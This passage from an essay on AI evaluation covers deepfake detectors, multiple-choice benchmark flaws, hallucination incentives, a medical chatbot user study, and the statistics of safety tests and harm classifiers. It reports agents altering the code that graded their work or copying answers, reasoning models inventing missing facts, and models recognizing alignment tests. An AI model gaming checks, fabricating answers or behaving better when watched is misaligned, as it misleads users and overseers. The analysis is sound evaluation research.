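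The original tests used older forgery methods and tidier material. Two of the video detectors were on average 21 points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the newer kind of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Further training on such videos cut the gap to about 5 points, which is good evidence that the detectors had done worse because the videos were unfamiliar. Other weaknesses were harder to remove. Even after further training, video detectors did much worse when only some of the faces were fake, or when the forger had altered something other than a face. Audio detectors were about 18 points less accurate when there was background music, which forgers often add.

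The material was also unusually difficult, because people tend to submit things they can't judge for themselves. A fact-checker can therefore reasonably expect a similar drop, but it would probably be smaller for someone scanning everything on a social network.

The gains from further training show that the problem lay largely in the training data, at least for audio. But the accuracies in the last column apply to more material from the same year and sources. Chandra and colleagues cut the audio into four-second segments, so the audio figures are reliable only if no recording had segments in both the training and test data. Image detectors gained less, perhaps because they had so few images to learn from. After its extra training, UFD classified every image as fake and was 63% accurate because 63% of the images were fake.

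Commercial detectors did better. The best were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images, though the audio figure is somewhat inflated because the team had used commercial detectors to help settle some of the audio labels. The best image detector found 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. That 99% depends on the high share of fakes in the test. Together, the two figures imply that the detector wrongly flags roughly 1% of real images, so on a website where one image in 100 is fake, about half or more of the images it flags would be real.

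*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), by developers of a detection system, lists other tests with similar results. Leading detectors performed close to chance on Chameleon, a set of generated images that had fooled people. In a benchmark from Sumsub, simple changes to picture quality defeated most openly available detectors. Developers can check for that weakness before release by compressing and resizing their own test images, as websites routinely do to uploaded images.

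## Benchmark scores as evidence of what language models can do

Unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a language model writes text, so it can answer in its own words, ask for missing details or reply "I don't know". Many tests that developers use to compare language models remove this freedom by listing a few possible answers, one of which is correct. Exam scores are now very high. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), four models from 2025 correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. People often take such a score as evidence that a model can give medical advice. That inference relies on the task premise, because answering an exam question and advising a patient are different tasks.

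### Multiple choice as a closed label set

A multiple-choice exam is a closed-set test. The right answer to every question is among the options, so a model never has to reject them all, and even a blind guess will sometimes be right.

The usual correction for guessing works as follows. Let $\kappa$ be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and suppose that it picks at random among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is

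$$A = \kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \kappa = \frac{4A-1}{3}$$

If a model guesses at random on four-option questions it can't answer, a score of 70% means that it knew 60% of the answers and guessed another 10% correctly. Examiners can get the same 60% by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, since 70 − 30/3 = 60.

The correction is too small if the model can rule out some of the options. Suppose it knows 40% of the answers and can eliminate two wrong options on each remaining question. It then guesses correctly on half of those questions and scores 40% + 30% = 70%. The formula again gives 60%, although the model could have answered only 40% of the questions without the options.

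The options in a multiple-choice question sometimes reveal the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose the right answer from the options alone.

| Benchmark | Accuracy expected from random choice | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
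| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (an enlarged science test) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four. A small model did slightly better with ten options than with four, although extra options ought to make guessing harder. A language model wrote many of the extra wrong answers, and they seem to have been easy to tell from the right one.

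The small model got 41% after training on other questions from the same benchmark, and 23% without that training. A model that also sees the question may ignore such cues entirely, so this result doesn't mean that 41% of a typical MMLU-Pro score comes from them. Nobody can tell from a model's score whether it used them.

### Taking away the right answer, or all the answers

One way to open a closed set of answers is to remove the correct one. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice for 68 of the questions. Six models then answered both versions and were told to reason step by step.

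All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29. The other three models each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the medicine would have kept its score, so the drop suggests that the models were matching familiar patterns. I think the result is also compatible with sound reasoning followed by a bad habit, though the harm to a patient would be much the same. A model could work out the right treatment, fail to find it on the list and choose the nearest option, because ordinary exams always list the right treatment.

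"None of the other answers" was correct on every question in the test, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. A fuller test would include questions where the phrase is a wrong option. The test also had only 68 questions, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Models wrote their own answers, and a second language model compared each one with the correct answer. This method, called answer matching, agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy dropped by more than 20% across the models tested, and the best model scored 60%. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, models often got a problem right in one format and wrong in the other.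 In 85% of these cases, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer without the options.

The models' ranking also changed. Several small chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved up when they answered freely, while some openly available models that had done well at multiple choice fell sharply. Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the study, elsewhere calls rankings the main scientific export of benchmarks. Rankings may hold when the data changes but still depend on the answer format.

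Free-answer tests also have drawbacks. Many exam questions make sense only with their options ("which of the following..."), so Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, and science and mathematics made up a larger share of those that remained. They also didn't test whether a model could get credit by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

Every question in these tests has a right answer, but users often ask questions that have none or leave out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. The benchmark draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and some are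 mathematics problems from which the researchers deleted necessary facts. A model passes if it declines to give a definite answer, for instance by asking for the missing information.

The leading models' results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) made almost no difference. Image classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy tended to be better at rejecting unknowns, but for language models the relationship depended on the dataset. Models that were better at mathematics were also better at noticing that a problem lacked information, but models that knew more about current affairs were worse at recognizing questions whose answers might have changed.

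Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning with the models' earlier versions, and found that the training made abstention worse by 24% on average. The models with extra training sometimes wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reasoning models, which had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but often did not state this.

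An automatic grader determined which responses counted as abstentions, with 88% accuracy on a hand-checked sample. That is accurate enough to separate near-perfect models from near-zero ones, but not to rank models with similar scores. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and some newer ones do much better on at least one simple kind of unanswerable question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed the answer "NA". GPT-5-nano described 0.5% of the invented species as if they were real, and the worst model, a small Llama, did so for 92%.

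### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Language models may guess so readily because their tests reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero, even when the model is guessing a stranger's birthday.

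Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and gives 5 correct answers and 35 false ones. The model that guesses scores 65% and the one that abstains scores 60%, although most people would rather use the model that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth might give less credit for an "I don't know" than for a fair answer containing some falsehoods. Their remedy is to put a penalty for errors into existing benchmarks and to state it in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining costs nothing, answering pays when

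$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 9 points raises this threshold to 90%. The traditional penalty of a third of a point sets it at 25%, so guessing still raises the expected score of anyone who can eliminate even one of four options.

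In a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated how errors would count, the version with the safeguard scored higher for every model and at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to pick the better answer instead of abstaining.)

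Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the model's answers were correct, even though it had been instructed to abstain when it was less than 75% confident.

The mathematics of the incentive is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of the problem the incentive explains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other accounts, which it treats as complementary. One relies on a proof that no computable language model can be right about every possible input. This limits what models can know, but they don't have to bluff. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be useless. The other account is that the problem comes from training on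 human preferences, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Such training could produce confident falsehoods even if every benchmark penalized errors.

Kalai and colleagues also trace hallucinations to an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict text. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. In their account, grading explains why later training does not remove these errors.

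There is some direct evidence that rewards affect how models handle uncertainty. Kirichenko and colleagues examined one model after each stage of its training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained instead with rewards that applied varying penalties for error. The model's stated confidence became a much better guide to whether it was right.

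However, models can improve while the leaderboards stay the same. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports significantly fewer hallucinations from GPT-5, and the 57 models asked about invented microbes differed enormously even though their developers faced much the same benchmarks. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scoring would discourage a useful safeguard, but not that any company rejected one for that reason.

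A model can have high accuracy and still frequently present guesses as fact. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set an accuracy record of 57% on the knowledge test AA-Omniscience in April 2026, but when it did not know the answer, it gave a confident wrong one nearly nine times out of ten. If that rate applies to every question it did not answer correctly, more than a third of its responses were false.

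Stated penalties rely on sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real answers don't divide so neatly, since a biography may contain one small error or ten serious ones. The right penalty also depends on how the answer will be used. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous.

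### Medical advice with a person in between

An exam question includes all the relevant facts, already selected by an expert, while a patient has to decide what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oxford tested how much this difference matters.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these scenarios, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would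 at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Person names one in the final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The rate of identifying a relevant condition fell by about 26 percentage points when the model talked to a person instead of working alone, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's answer. The control group did significantly better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

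The transcripts suggest why. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models mentioned about two possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. After people chose among them, 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were relevant, barely more than in the models' lists. The models were also inconsistent: when two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

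Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these failures. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which its users scored below 20%. They then replaced the users with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

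The participants weren't ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more or less carefully than they did. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, with models that are now far behind the best. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether users would benefit. A model that asked good questions, as a doctor does, could plausibly recover much of the first loss. The 34.5% is therefore weak evidence about current chatbots, but neither exams nor simulated patients predicted it, which is a good reason to test new chatbots with people. The journal's *Publisher Correction* (2026) changed only the axis labels of a chart.

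### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. The term applies to the gap between answering exam questions and giving medical advice. A test of "reasoning" has low construct validity if models can pass it by recognizing familiar questions, however many questions it contains.

Andrew Bean, who led the medical study, also led *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of current practice. The reviewers selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models from 46,114 papers at leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded how each paper defined what it measured, where its questions came from, how it scored the answers and what it claimed.

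| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being measured | 78.2% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions concerned abilities whose meaning is disputed. Many benchmarks also relied on convenience sampling, using whatever questions were easy to obtain. The review's recommendations put the total at 27.0%, but the figures in its results section add up to about 39%, with 12.3% of benchmarks using only convenience samples and another 27.0% using them in part.

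Convenience can distort what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on AIME questions may therefore not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. The lack of statistics is also serious, since 84% of the papers included none that would help readers judge whether a difference between two models was due to chance, let alone any that allowed for clustered questions.

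When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Differences of a few percentage points between categories therefore mean little, but 16.0% is low even allowing for this disagreement. Only 18.5% of the benchmarks used multiple choice exclusively, so the flaws of that format don't apply to all of them.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity with data. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and that order should differ somewhat from the ranking on a knowledge test. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for the main analysis. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Models' answers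 to individual questions followed the same pattern, and a single underlying ability predicted them nearly as well as separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge.

Desai and colleagues estimated how much a shared concept and a shared answer format each contributed to the similarity between two benchmarks' rankings. In a group of benchmarks that included reasoning and reading comprehension, the shared format contributed twice as much as the shared concept (0.275 against 0.138).

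These results can be read more favourably. Models that are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others, and Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of this general ability. A high score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore be decent evidence that a model is capable overall, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is good at reasoning in particular.

### Reading what an agent did

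A single score leaves out even more for an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps to complete a task. Most benchmarks check only whether the final result is correct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should also read the log, the record of the agent's instructions, actions and results.

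Researchers read hundreds of logs and compared what they found with reports from several evaluation groups. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts, copied a software fix from the project's later history, or altered the code that marked their work. Others were too low because a tool was missing or the marking was faulty. One scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outcome score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because the test was broken.

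Kirgis and colleagues' own case study was the airline part of τ-Bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. The measure was how often an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. This is demanding, since an agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed in all five only 59% of the time. Using the logs, they found errors and ambiguities in the tasks and concluded that the reported results had understated leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. The logs also showed failures that could have serious consequences in real use.

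Logs can also show whether a correct result would be useful. In one study, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. A buyer who took the pass rate as the share of usable fixes would have overestimated that share by about a factor of two.

Reading logs takes time, and the people or programs that do it make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that no designer can anticipate every shortcut, and that examining existing logs costs far less than running more tests. How thorough the reading must be depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to establish that an agent sometimes deletes a customer's data, but estimating how often shortcuts inflate a score requires a systematic count. Neither is possible if developers publish only the scores, though logs are now available for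 several leading benchmarks.

### Paid freelance projects

Despite these weaknesses, rising scores have accompanied large gains on work that can't be done by eliminating wrong options. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counts how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

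A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is very hard to explain by better guessing, because the agent has to produce the finished work and a random attempt has practically no chance of matching a professional's. The choice of tasks also helps with construct validity, because somebody was willing to pay for each job. Anyone who attributes the recent progress of language models to flawed exams also has to explain this result.

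The index is still closed in one important way, because it includes only projects for which there is a professional's finished work to compare with, and those projects were all possible. Real clients also send contradictory instructions, forget to attach files and ask for things that can't be done. A good freelancer will question the brief or turn down the job, but the index gives an agent little opportunity to show that it would do the same.

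The 41.3% is also an average over a particular mix of work. A firm that needs only one kind of project could see a much higher or lower rate. If it sent an agent 100 projects like those in the index, about 59 of the results would fall short of a professional's standard, and someone would have to find them. An agent that identified its own failures would save the firm much of that checking, but it would not score any higher on the index.

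## Benchmark scores as evidence that a model is safe

An agent that completes a difficult freelance project has shown it can do such work. Claims about safety are harder to support because they are usually claims that something will never, or almost never, happen. Developers often test them with a fixed list of harmful prompts, such as requests for help with a crime. They send each prompt to the model, and a person or another model judges whether the reply is harmful. AdvBench, one of the best-known lists, has 520 prompts, and a good model may refuse all of them.

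### No failures in 520 prompts

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a share $p$ of prompts like these. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

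The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. With 300 trials it gives 1%, the rule of thumb in the biometric testing standard. With 520 it gives just under 0.6%, or about one failure in 174 prompts.

This finding is real but weaker than "no harmful replies" suggests. If a service received a million such prompts a month, the result would be compatible with more than 5,000 harmful replies a month.

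The bound also applies only to prompts like those on the list. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model could fail only on prompts that testers rarely use and the public uses constantly. A test with no failures would then put no limit on the failure rate in public use.

The independence of the results is also doubtful, because benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. If the 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the effective sample size would be about 274 and the bound would rise to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

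Testers also have to decide whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. For four of the 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), the model produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

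### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model: that it fails at a rate $p_u$, which would be unacceptable, or at a lower rate $p_s$, which would be acceptable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

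$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The table assumes 520 prompts, an acceptable rate half the unacceptable one, and equal prior probabilities for the two rates.

| Unacceptable rate | Failures expected at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of that rate after a clean result | Prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
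|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.073 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |

Kaur's arithmetic is correct. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520, so a clean result is evidence against that failure rate. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 will probably pass, so a clean result lowers the reader's probability that the model has that failure rate only from 50% to 44%.

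The evidence is still weak if we compare against a model that never fails instead of one with half the failure rate, because a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result. The first row only favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, and for some harms 0.5% would be far too high.

Kaur finds that, at a rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. Both results favour the safer hypothesis, because even one failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. The comparison therefore does not show that a clean test outweighs a failure found elsewhere. Below a rate of about 0.27%, a single failure counts against the model, and below about 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

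For rare harms, Kaur recommends better tests rather than more prompts. Suppose a team of expert testers would get a harmful result from 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team gets no harmful result from a model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Matching that would take about 4,400 prompts at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 0.67. The team's result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it succeeds against both kinds of model. Testers can estimate part of this by trying their procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

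### What safety benchmarks contain

Even with better statistics, a benchmark's prompts might not represent the harms people worry about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

| What the reviewers recorded | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Used fixed, predefined data | 186 | 89% |
| Covered only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
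| Relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Tested single exchanges, with one prompt and one reply | 143 | 68% |
| Based definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |

Fixed data make results repeatable, but a single exchange can't reveal a problem that develops over a long conversation, and a pass-or-fail rate gives an insult the same weight as instructions that could get someone killed. Only 36 of the benchmarks reviewed distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. These counts come from hand coding and are meant as indicative.

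Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity in vocabulary of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Benchmark authors could fairly reply that they meant to imitate malicious users, who are a small minority. Kaur accepts this and notes that no large public collection of real malicious prompts exists for comparison.

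A safety score may also combine several different tendencies. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked this for HELM Safety, a leaderboard hosted by Stanford, in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Four of its datasets appear to measure a single tendency, how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, and average pass rates were between 92% and 94%. Those three datasets do little to rank the models, although they still provide evidence about failure rates on their own prompts. Stewart and colleagues therefore concentrated on HarmBench, using results for 81 models on 398 items.

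The researchers first tested construct validity by checking whether a single scale could explain which models passed which items. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. The best version with one scale had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with three scales, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text. With three scales, the typical probability given to the correct outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. The copyright items stood out most, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorized it. But two scales still predicted better than one after the researchers removed those items.

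The second test compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If one tendency explains the scores, two models equally inclined to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item, whichever company made them. On 13 items, the likelihood differed by company. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one item still showed a difference. This suggests that the overall score had mixed different behaviours, but the separate matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies. The groups are small, and models from the same company are not independent.

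A buyer could see the same score for two models that fail in different ways. The 398 items consist of 199 direct requests, 99 contextual requests and 100 requests about copyright. In an invented example, one model refuses everything except the copyright requests, while another refuses all the copyright and contextual requests but complies with 100 of the direct ones. Both pass 298 items and score 75%, but the second model complies with about half of the direct requests, which are the plainly dangerous ones.

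Comparing developers is harder still when they use different tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently to the ten leading models it examined.

### Classifiers that flag harmful requests

Many developers add a second safeguard, a classifier that screens each prompt and flags harmful ones. This is a recognition system in the ordinary sense, trained on particular categories of harm. If it has to name the category, a new kind of harm is an unknown input. If it only has to label prompts "harmful" or "harmless", a new kind of harm still has a correct label, so the difficulty is a change of conditions.

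In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, tested classifiers trained to read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The tests used about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the AUROC for one language model was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each collection out of the training data in turn. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

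The cause resembles contributor overlap, except that the classifier can recognize collections rather than people. Six of the collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognizing the collection. A separate classifier identified the collection correctly 96.6% of the time. This can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy still fell 12.5 points on five collections that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to eliminating the drop.

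False alarms also increased. One of the harmless collections consists of Enron emails. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of them in the ordinary test, but 17.4% when it had not trained on any Enron emails. A company that used it to screen office email could reasonably expect a rate closer to 17.4%, at least until it had trained the classifier on its own messages.

Fomin then removed whole categories from the training data. When one of the two collections of harmful requests was left out at a time, the classifier caught 71.1% of these requests. When both were left out, it caught 44.6%. For two other categories of malicious prompt, removing the whole category lowered detection by only about one more point, so a category's absence from training does not always matter much.

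Islam and Surdeanu (2026) found a similar pattern in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. They removed four topics from a small classifier's training data and tested it on those topics. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Topic | Topic included in training | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
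| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that their classifier learned general signs of danger, and three of the four results support this conclusion. The misinformation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a closely related topic, material harm caused by misinformation, remained in the training data. Copyright has fewer closely related topics, which may be why its score fell so far. A fair test of new harms should therefore also exclude closely related topics from the training data.

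Changing the source of the prompts had a larger effect than removing most topics. The largest version of the classifier scored 87.7 on new prompts from the collection it was trained on, 81.6 on a second collection, and 61.7 on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' conversations. ToxicChat is difficult even for a different classifier trained specifically on it, which scored 82.2. Perhaps 20 points of the drop therefore reflect unfamiliar material, though the two classifiers also differ in design and size.

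### When a model recognizes the test

Every result so far assumes that the model behaves the same when tested as when used. A photograph classifier cannot detect whether it is being tested, but a language model sometimes can, because test prompts often differ from ordinary ones. It may then behave more safely during the test than it would in ordinary use.

Models now commonly recognize tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

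A short calculation shows why longer tests can't solve this. Suppose that, with probability $s$, an unsafe model recognizes the whole test and behaves well throughout for that reason. Otherwise it fails on a share $p$ of the prompts. Its chance of a clean result is

$$s + (1-s)(1-p)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as the test gets longer, so if a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio can never fall below $s$. With $s$ equal to 0.5, even a million clean trials could at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur argues more generally that when one decision by the model governs all its answers, those answers are no longer independent evidence.

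The 96% is not an estimate of $s$, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and even a model that is sure may act as it always does. To estimate $s$, researchers would have to find out how often suspicion changes behaviour. Failures in a test that the model recognizes are also somewhat ambiguous, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction may do things that it would not do if it believed the scenario was real.

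### Tests built from real use

One response is to base tests on what people actually ask. Prompts from real conversations should be harder to recognize as a test, and they also make it possible to estimate how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's rate of compliance by that frequency:

$$\text{frequency in use} = (1-\text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

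The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The refusal rates come from a safety benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests not refused, per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
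| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. Yu and colleagues print about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't match the formula and put the two categories in the wrong order. Their general point still holds after the correction. The model was about seven times as likely to comply with a sexual request as with one about self-harm, but because sexual requests are much more common, it would comply with about 800 times as many of them.

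These numbers don't measure harm, because the formula gives every reply equal weight, and 11 bad replies about self-harm could easily do more damage than 9,000 sexual stories. Refusing is sometimes the mistake, since a person in distress needs more than "I can't help with that". The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark ones, and that WildChat's users resemble those of other chatbots.

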